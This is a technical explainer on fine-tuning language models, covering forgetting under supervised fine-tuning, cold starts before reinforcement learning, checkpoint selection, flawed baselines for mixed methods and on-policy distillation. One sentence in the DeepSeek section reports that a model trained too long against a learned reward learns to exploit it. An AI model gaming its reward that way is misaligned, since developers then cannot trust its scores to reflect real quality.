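Others had already linked forgetting to the learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ prevented much of the loss of general ability from training on medical calculations or product classification, and the models usually still learned the new skill nearly as well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared one-billion-parameter models at the same SFT loss. Those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations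 had rotated further from the starting model's.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain everything. Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT runs included a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, and RL still had the better trade-off. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, choosing settings for both learning and retention. SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks. A self-distillation method that used the same demonstrations but trained on the model's own text gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods were about equal.

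Recent papers still report severe forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), general capabilities fall by an average of 33.2 points after SFT. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models that learn tasks in sequence forget little when trained with RL, but the forgetting returns when SFT replaces RL.

The problem seems to persist in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same SFT trade-off in chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Joshi and colleagues found that the choice of settings mattered as much at 14 billion as at 7 billion. Neither group tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

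Some of the forgetting may be lost ability to give a usable answer rather than lost knowledge. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' models lost 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers, such as code and mathematics, but only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests.

### Training on the model's own text

If outside text is part of the problem, developers could train the model on text it wrote itself, still using the ordinary SFT loss. How recently the model wrote that text appears to matter. Chen and colleagues had the starting models write five answers to every training prompt, then ran SFT on all the correct answers for two epochs, which still caused severe forgetting. When the models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, they matched or beat models trained on outside text at the new task, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch is more efficient than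 sampling at every step, as RL does.

SFT on text saved from an RL run also works well. Models fine-tuned on answers from Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained with GRPO itself. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a similar result for models that learn jigsaw puzzles from images, and finds that even a short RL phase produces suitable text. But producing this text requires a reward, which developers who have only demonstrations may lack.

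A model can instead restate a demonstration in its own way. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a demonstration for each tool-use problem and asked for its own response. It solved every problem with the demonstrations and 42% without them. Its responses also stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, against 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT. The paper uses the prompted model as the teacher in a form of on-policy distillation.

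*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) still trains on outside text but reduces the weight of tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the model. Such tokens are common in SFT data and rare in the model's own samples. The method causes less forgetting than standard SFT, but it doesn't check whether the model's confident predictions are right, so it could also slow the correction of confident mistakes.

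Developers can also keep the outside demonstrations and add text the model wrote itself on other subjects. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. First, they had the model write freely from only the marker that begins a document, which produced text resembling its pre-training data. Then, during fine-tuning, they penalised the model for changing its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks of science and general knowledge, but these tests may have missed damage to free-form answers.

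Ordinary next-token training on another model's pre-training data, by contrast, caused more forgetting than adding no extra text. Self-written text is also of limited help when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a tiny model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn more Spanish without losing some of its English, however strongly they penalised changes.

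## What supervised fine-tuning contributes before reinforcement learning

Most developers run SFT first and RL afterwards, so RL starts from a model that already carries any improvements or damage from SFT. When the SFT stage is short and serves mainly to prepare the model for RL, researchers call it a cold start.

### Why RL needs some successes

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns from a prompt only if some of the sampled answers are right and others are wrong. If it samples eight answers, each right with probability $p$, the chance that all eight are wrong is $(1-p)^8$, which is 99% for $p = 0.001$, 66% for $p = 0.05$ and 6% for $p = 0.3$.

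An SFT stage that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5% would look like a modest gain on a benchmark. But it raises the share of prompts with at least one success from 0.8% to 34%, a 42-fold increase. Sampling more answers is an expensive substitute. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of a single success, compared with 14 at 5%. (Success can also be too common. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight answers right 66% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that prompt either.)

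Developers can also change the reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends starting with SFT, then adding partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero. With partial credit, eight wrong answers can get different scores, which gives GRPO differences to learn from.

### Coverage

The success rate depends on how much probability the model gives to good responses, which theorists call coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with the distribution $\pi_D$ that produced the training data:

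$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

$\text{Cov}_N$ measures coverage as the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too improbable, so a lower value means better coverage. Here $N$ is the number of responses the model writes in best-of-N sampling, where a grader keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that a low $\text{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. RL probably needs some form of coverage too, but they note that nobody knows the minimal conditions.

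KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that same ratio, while $\text{Cov}_N$ counts how often the ratio is very large. A model can therefore have a good average and poor coverage. For example, suppose each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is also the demonstration, and compare two models:

| Model | Probability of the correct response | Average loss | $\text{Cov}_{64}$ | pass@1 | pass@64 |
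|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.05 on every prompt | 3.00 | 0% | 5% | 96% |
| Uneven | 0.9 on 80% of prompts, 0.00001 on the rest | 2.39 | 20% | 72% | 80% |

The uneven model has the lower cross-entropy loss and is far better on a single attempt, but on a fifth of the prompts it would almost never succeed during RL. The even model has much more room to improve, and it succeeds often enough on every prompt for RL to improve it.

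The loss can also make coverage look worse than it is. If one response in 1,000 is of a kind that happens to be missing from the training sample, a model may give that kind zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but $\text{Cov}_N$ is only 0.1%. The KL divergence of a whole response also tends to grow with its length. A general bound based on this divergence suggests that best-of-N needs about $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$ attempts to fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. For the even model and a 10% failure rate, the bound gives $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion attempts, although 45 are enough.

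The paper's main theorem is more encouraging for SFT. It shows that next-token training leads to good coverage even when the KL divergence stays large, and the guarantee doesn't depend explicitly on response length. Each time a model assigns a demonstration only $1/N$ of its true probability, this adds $\log N$ to its loss relative to the true distribution's, so a model that does this often can't be the best fit to the data. Like Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation, the theorem requires that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data.

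In practice, coverage can still get worse during training. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths in graphs, the KL divergence kept improving even after coverage began to deteriorate. For large $N$, coverage predicted whether a model would find a correct answer in $N$ attempts better than KL divergence did.

### DeepSeek removes SFT and puts it back

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) traces the usual order of SFT followed by RL to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), where demonstrations gave the model a sound starting point and RL then adjusted it to human preferences. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this order could limit reasoning, because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking.

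DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone, starting from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. It rewarded the model for correct final answers, or programs that passed their tests, and for following a simple format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on AIME24 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The starting success rate helps explain why reinforcement learning worked without a cold start. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, and at a success rate of 15.6%, at least one of the 16 is correct about 93% of the time. The model's pre-training data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it had probably seen plenty of worked reasoning even without an SFT stage.

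R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored 46.6% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, below the pre-trained model's 58.6%.

For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put SFT back and gave a "primarily product-driven" reason. They sampled answers from R1-Zero to thousands of prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational, first-person style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The demonstrations therefore contained reasoning that RL had already produced. (DeepSeek speaks of thousands of cold-start examples, while Lambert gives a figure of more than 100,000.)

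After this cold start came RL on reasoning problems, a second SFT stage with about 800,000 examples, and a final RL stage that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. These are the scores after each stage, in percent:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1: cold start | R1: first RL | R1: second SFT | R1: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
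| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning on the small cold-start dataset alone closed most of the gap between 15.6% and R1-Zero's score on AIME24. It also made the model much better at following instructions.

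The finished R1 wasn't clearly better at reasoning than R1-Zero. It led by about half a problem out of 30 on AIME24, and did worse on the science questions and the Chinese olympiad. Bringing SFT back mainly improved coding, instruction following and chat. SFT may not have caused all of the losses, since DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

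DeepSeek's researchers give another reason for SFT, separate from getting RL started. Writing and open-ended questions have no reliable checker, and a model trained too long against a learned reward learns to exploit it. The researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage and relied on demonstrations for much of the rest.

### When a cold start helps

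Pure RL had failed in DeepSeek's earlier attempts with smaller models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't improve. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL alone reached 47.0% on AIME24, about 26 points below the Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained only with SFT on R1's outputs. Size isn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% with RL alone, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

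Those results compare SFT with RL, but testing a cold start requires running RL after different amounts of SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, more SFT examples raised both the score after SFT and the final score after RL. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT substantially raised the score before RL, but the final score stayed the same. Qwen3 probably didn't need SFT to find its first successes because it could already solve enough of the RL problems.

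Agents that use tools have an additional problem, because a malformed command gets no reward however good the reasoning behind it. Suppose an agent would find the right answer 40% of the time if its commands were valid, but it writes a valid series of commands in only 1% of attempts. Its success rate is 0.4%, and if it makes eight attempts, all eight fail 97% of the time. If SFT raises that 1% to 95% without making the agent any better at finding answers, the success rate becomes 38%, and all eight attempts fail only 2% of the time.

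Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, describe preparing the model for RL as the main purpose of SFT for agents that search the web and write up what they find. Most developers of such agents start with a small set of complete examples that show how to plan, call a tool with valid arguments, read the result and write an answer. They then switch from imitation to RL, which trains the agent on whether it succeeds.

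A cold start can be useful even if it doesn't raise the final score. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct searches Wikipedia, records facts in a store and answers from them, with every action written in a strict format. For the cold start, the researchers let the model attempt the task, kept 600 successful and correctly formatted runs, and fine-tuned the model on them for two epochs. The figures are the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks:

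| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| Cold start | 32.3% | 49.5% |

(The seven separate scores behind the 49.5% actually average 49.8%.)

RL without the cold start sometimes collapsed, with the agent producing garbled commands that the program couldn't run. This never happened after the cold start. The small difference in final scores is unsurprising, because the untrained agent was already right about a third of the time and RL also rewarded useful facts and partly correct answers, so it rarely lacked a signal to learn from. The 600 examples had also come from the model itself, so they were unlikely to have taught it new ways to search.

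### How SFT can leave a worse starting point

Kang and colleagues point out that separate teams often handle SFT and RL, each with its own targets. The SFT team tends to hand over the model with the best benchmark score. This can be the wrong model, because the training that raises the score may also reduce the variety of responses available to RL.

One measure of that variety is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Zhu, Xie and colleagues' experiments with proximal SFT, which limits how far each update can raise a token's probability, show how entropy can fall. With ordinary SFT on long mathematical reasoning, entropy dropped noticeably after every pass through the data. With the proximal version it changed smoothly and didn't collapse. Zhu and colleagues then ran the same RL on both models:

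| Model and SFT method | Mathematics after SFT | Mathematics after RL | Other tasks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | 48.0% | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal | 47.0% | 53.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | 36.8% | 40.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, proximal | 35.9% | 41.8% | 62.0% |

For both models, ordinary SFT was ahead in mathematics before RL and behind afterwards. These differences are only about a point, so they may be partly due to chance. The gap on other tasks is larger, and about two thirds of it comes from IFEval. Ordinary SFT had already lowered the Qwen model's score on that test by about 20 points, and RL on mathematics did not recover any of the loss.

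So RL can't be relied on to repair the damage SFT does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that on unfamiliar tasks RL recovers part of the ability a model lost during SFT, but can't restore all of it if the model has badly overfitted.

SFT can also teach a model to imitate reasoning it can't use, as happened with Ren and colleagues' weaker models. The survey describes synthetic tasks in which how well RL generalised depended on the content of the demonstrations. RL produced a model that could handle new kinds of problems after SFT on the separate basic skills, but not after SFT on complete solutions. A model may copy the outline of a complete solution without mastering each step, leaving RL with no reliable steps to recombine.

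Kang and colleagues found that training on only the shortest examples raised the score after SFT faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower final score after RL. Short examples resemble what the model would write anyway, so it learns them quickly and gains little from them. The paper also cites work in which examples designed to show exploration lowered the score after SFT but raised it after RL.

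Training length had a similar effect. Eight passes over the same data took four times the compute of two passes and gave a better score after SFT, but a worse one after RL. With Qwen3-4B-Base, further passes steadily lowered the score after RL. But some repetition helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

Some newer SFT methods aim to give RL a good starting point rather than to get the best immediate score. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off these methods face, in which strong pressure to match the demonstrations improves imitation but can remove the alternatives that RL needs to explore. One approach raises the probability of the demonstrated token while preserving the relative probabilities of the others. Another, PEAR, uses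 importance sampling to reweight demonstrations and suppresses negative samples.

### Choosing a checkpoint for RL

RL runs are expensive, so developers want to know in advance which SFT model to use. Kang and colleagues looked for a way to predict a model's score after RL by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, pass@1 after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

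One of the two proposed alternatives is the validation loss, the SFT loss on examples held back from training. As SFT continued, pass@1 kept improving, but the validation loss eventually rose sharply, and the models with high validation losses gained less from RL.

The other is pass@64. A direct estimate would need many batches of 64 answers, but one can also draw $n$ answers once, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

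$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem. With 256 answers of which one is correct, pass@64 is 25%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@64. Suppose one solves every problem 30% of the time, and the other solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but their pass@64 is about 100% and 50%. With eight attempts per prompt, the first model gets no signal from 6% of prompts and the second gets none from about 51%.

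The table shows how well each predictor ranked the SFT models by their final score after RL. The numbers are Spearman correlations, where 1 means the predicted and actual rankings are identical.

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Validation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
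| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Validation losses aren't comparable between models trained on different kinds of examples, because each dataset has its own validation text and some text is harder to predict. They seem useful for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, even though cross-entropy is generally a weak guide to coverage. An overfitted model probably gives very low probabilities to good reasoning it hasn't seen, which raises the loss and also makes that reasoning hard to find during RL.

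Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any model that has both a lower score and a higher validation loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict the final score itself, one can run RL on a few of the models and fit a line. This prediction was less dependable than the ranking for Mistral when the number of examples and passes varied. In that case, pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation in final scores, with a large margin of error.

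Sampling hundreds of long answers to every test problem also takes a lot of compute, though less than RL runs that took up to five days each. Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints by coverage, which can avoid sampling. For each checkpoint, their method counts the held-out demonstrations that a rival checkpoint makes at least $N$ times more probable. It then picks the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. On the graph problems, this picked better models for best-of-N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. They didn't test it with RL, and Kang and colleagues tested their predictors only on mathematics and only with GRPO.

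## Methods that combine the two signals

Demonstrations are most useful on problems where all of a model's own attempts fail, because GRPO provides no training signal on those problems. Several methods therefore supply demonstrations during RL instead of in a separate SFT stage beforehand. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) calls these mixed-policy methods and examines five of them, including LUFFY, HPT and SRFT.

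### Demonstrations inside RL

LUFFY adds demonstrations to GRPO's groups. If a model fails all seven of its own attempts at a problem, GRPO normally gets no signal because the rewards are all equal. Adding a correct demonstration makes them unequal, giving the demonstration an advantage of 2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38.

The model didn't sample the demonstration's tokens, so they need a different weight from its own. Weighting each token by its probability $\pi$ under the model would nearly silence the unlikely ones, which is also the weakness of Dynamic Fine-Tuning. LUFFY replaces $\pi$ with

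$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The gradient of $f$ is the gradient of $\log \pi$ multiplied by $\lambda\pi/(\pi+\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, this multiplier is 0.083 for a token at probability 0.01 and 0.09 for one at 0.9, so a surprising token counts almost as much as a familiar one.

HPT uses one of the two signals for each problem. It runs SFT on the demonstration if all the sampled answers are wrong, and GRPO otherwise. With eight samples, the chance of SFT on a problem falls from 66% to 6% as the model's success rate on it rises from 5% to 30%. HPT therefore uses the demonstrations less as the model improves, and nobody has to decide when to switch from SFT to RL.

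*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both losses in every batch. It applies an RL loss to the model's own answers, and both an SFT loss and an RL loss to the demonstrations. A weight based on the model's entropy balances the two losses.

Fu and colleagues argue for combining SFT and RL in a single stage, based on experiments that ran them separately. SFT moved the model's output probabilities far from the starting model's. RL then improved the scores while moving the probabilities part of the way back, which suggests that SFT had gone too far. After 350 steps of SFT, performance also dipped at the start of RL. On five mathematics benchmarks, RL alone averaged 49.4%, and adding SFT afterward lowered this to 37.4%. SFT followed by RL averaged 52.5%, and the single-stage SRFT averaged 59.1%.

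### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

The case for mixing the two signals depends on how well the ordinary sequence, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, performs. Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had lowered its results in much of the literature on mixing.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and takes one step with the total. DeepSpeed can also save memory by running the optimiser on the CPU. From September 2024, that option passed only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimiser. With eight micro-batches, for example, training would ignore seven eighths of the data without crashing or printing a warning.

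The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a post-training library, averaged the loss. It took the mean within each mini-batch and then the mean of those means, so tokens in mini-batches with fewer tokens counted more. The shortcut comes from pre-training, where it is harmless because every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

The mixed methods ran on a different library, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with. LUFFY's SFT baseline used the affected software, and Prefix-RFT, another of the five methods, took its baselines from LUFFY. ReLIFT and HPT probably had the same problem, but their developers haven't published enough detail to confirm it.

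Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each fix separately and with both together. The average score over six benchmarks was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 after fixing only the loss, 53.4 after fixing only the optimiser and 54.0 after fixing both. SFT in the other library scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the repaired version is correct.

SRFT's baseline was also weak because Fu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups did, with larger batches. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones. In the comparisons of forgetting, a learning rate that was too high seems to have hurt SFT, so an error in either direction can weaken a baseline.

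When SFT was implemented correctly, the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL scored higher in mathematics than the methods that combine them. All the methods used about 46,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the combined methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, and quoted published scores for the other three. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on the problems RL can't solve.

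| Method | Source of the scores | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, general knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | New runs | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | New runs | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | Rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | Quoted | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Quoted | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
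| HPT | Quoted | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

(The mathematics average covers six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama, so the two columns aren't comparable.)

SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 with Llama. With Llama, even SFT alone beat every mixed method. On the five benchmarks that Fu and colleagues used, the repaired SFT-then-RL sequence averages 62.5 with Qwen. Their own version of the sequence averages ten points less, and SRFT averages 59.1.

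The reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT used a single random seed each, and LUFFY scored 46.3, below the 50.1 its developers had reported. The published score would still trail by seven points. The lead over SRFT is less certain because the two scores come from runs by different groups.

Llama had seen little mathematics in pre-training, which probably explains the large gap. After SFT, it started RL at about 60% of the available reward. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the same model started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. A few demonstrations mixed into each batch were apparently not enough for a model that first had to learn the subject.

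The extra stage doesn't necessarily require more compute. With Qwen, SFT followed by only 50 steps of RL at a higher learning rate still averaged 55.6 in mathematics. It used $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT.

SRFT did stay ahead of SFT followed by RL on the general-knowledge tests, by 62.5 to 59.9. Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the difference is about a dozen questions. SFT alone scored 24.6% on that test, no better than guessing among four options. Adding RL brought the score back up to 40.6%, while SRFT reached 46.4%. Mixing the two signals may therefore avoid some of the damage that a separate SFT stage does outside mathematics.

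These results undermine the published evidence for mixing, but they don't show that mixing is useless. None of these papers includes a test of a mixed stage after a proper SFT stage. The experiments also cover just two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

None of these methods gives the model's own text more than one grade per response. On-policy distillation gives every token its own score. It works as follows:

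1. The student model writes a response to a prompt.
2. A teacher model reads the response and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. This takes one pass, because the text already exists.
3. For each token, the software compares the student's probability with the teacher's.
4. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less likely if the teacher rated it lower.

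The loss is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Training treats the text the student has written as fixed and changes only its next-token probabilities at each position. In the simplest implementation, which Thinking Machines describes, an existing RL program needs only a new advantage for each token:

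$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Take model B, which words the pens answer well but usually gets the digit wrong, and suppose it writes "Three pens at 3 euros each cost 8 euros." These are the advantages for two of the tokens, and for the 9 if the model had written that:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
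| cost | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.01 | −4.44 |
| 9 (if sampled) | 0.10 | 0.98 | +2.28 |

On-policy distillation, like DAgger, corrects an error where the student made it. GRPO would have given all the tokens in the student's response the same advantage, and SFT would have trained only on the demonstration's wording.

A large team can also compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. In the example, the student then learns about the 9 at this position even though it wrote an 8. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the sampled-token version gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable, so DeepSeek used the full vocabulary.

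The direction of the divergence can be chosen independently of whose text the model trains on. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model that also trains on its own responses, but with a forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens plus one category for all other tokens.

### What the teacher's scores leave out

The teacher's penalties do not depend on whether the final answer is correct. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a larger Qwen model that can solve the problem, penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens.

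It can also penalise word choices that don't matter, because the advantage reflects the teacher's habits as well as its knowledge. If the student begins with "Altogether" 30% of the time and the teacher would do so 2% of the time, the word gets an advantage of −2.7, even if the sentence turns out to be correct.

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so it doesn't reward the student for doing better than the teacher. If the student found a shorter proof, the loss would penalize it like a mistake. RL with a checker doesn't limit the student to the teacher's level.

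Like RL, on-policy distillation depends on what the student already writes. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested this on competition problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. With one teacher, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But after drawing up to 1,024 samples from the original student and checking the disputed solutions by hand, the researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve. This may be partly because both teachers were produced by running RL on the original student, so they may have had few new abilities to pass on.

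SFT can train the student on text that it would never have sampled. Thinking Machines therefore applies the method to models that have already had supervised training on the subject.

### Cost and accuracy

The best-known figures come from the Qwen team at Alibaba, in the technical report on Qwen3. The team first trained a student on teachers' responses, then continued with either RL or on-policy distillation:

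| Training | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computing time. The comparison is somewhat tilted in its favor because it leaves out the training of the teacher, which included RL. This hardly matters for a company that wants models in several sizes, since it can use one teacher to train them all.

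Thinking Machines reproduced the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The company estimates that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation used one-ninth as much compute as SFT if the SFT data already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if a teacher model had to generate it. The two-million figure is extrapolated well beyond the data, so these savings are rough estimates.

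In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. Apparently, most of the compute in RL is used to search for a strategy that works, and copying that strategy takes much less. The copy nearly matched its teacher even when trained only on 5,120 sampled answers to a single mathematics problem. Repeating one problem in RL often leads a model to memorise the answer, but here each new attempt gets new scores along the way.

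The teacher can also be an earlier version of the model. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, then brought IFEval back up to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%.

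### How 2026 models use it

On-policy distillation was originally used to train small students, but developers of large models in 2026 mostly use it to merge specialists. RL on one skill tends to weaken others, so they train separate models for mathematics, programming, search and so on. A single student then learns from all of them, with each prompt going to the teacher for its subject.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an early version at large scale, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. SFT on millions of examples came first, then RL to produce the specialists, then distillation. Xiaomi also added a reward for the outcome:

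$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is an ordinary RL advantage. It scores the answer, which the first term does not do. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), which describes the same formula in the later MiMo-V2.5, adds that this term keeps the student from being limited to the performance of any single teacher.

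The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks. On a mathematics competition, it scored 84.4 to the best teacher's 82.6. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 73.4, up from 67.8 before distillation but below the best teacher's 74.2. It fell short by 3.9 points on creative writing and by 6.3 on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web. The report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is therefore too strong.

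*DeepSeek-V4* replaces its predecessor's final round of RL on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, each with SFT followed by GRPO, then merged them into one model using distillation alone. RL still produces the abilities, but the final model learns them from the specialists' probabilities.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection, trained using two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for conversation and safety. Each teacher went through a short SFT stage to learn formats and tool syntax, then RL. The student also started with SFT, on both teachers' datasets and on responses sampled from the finished teachers. Reflection found the sampled responses important for reaching the teachers' level, but SFT alone didn't recover both sets of abilities, and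 on-policy distillation closed the remaining gap.

(This differs from the result in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, so it isn't settled how often the second step is necessary.)

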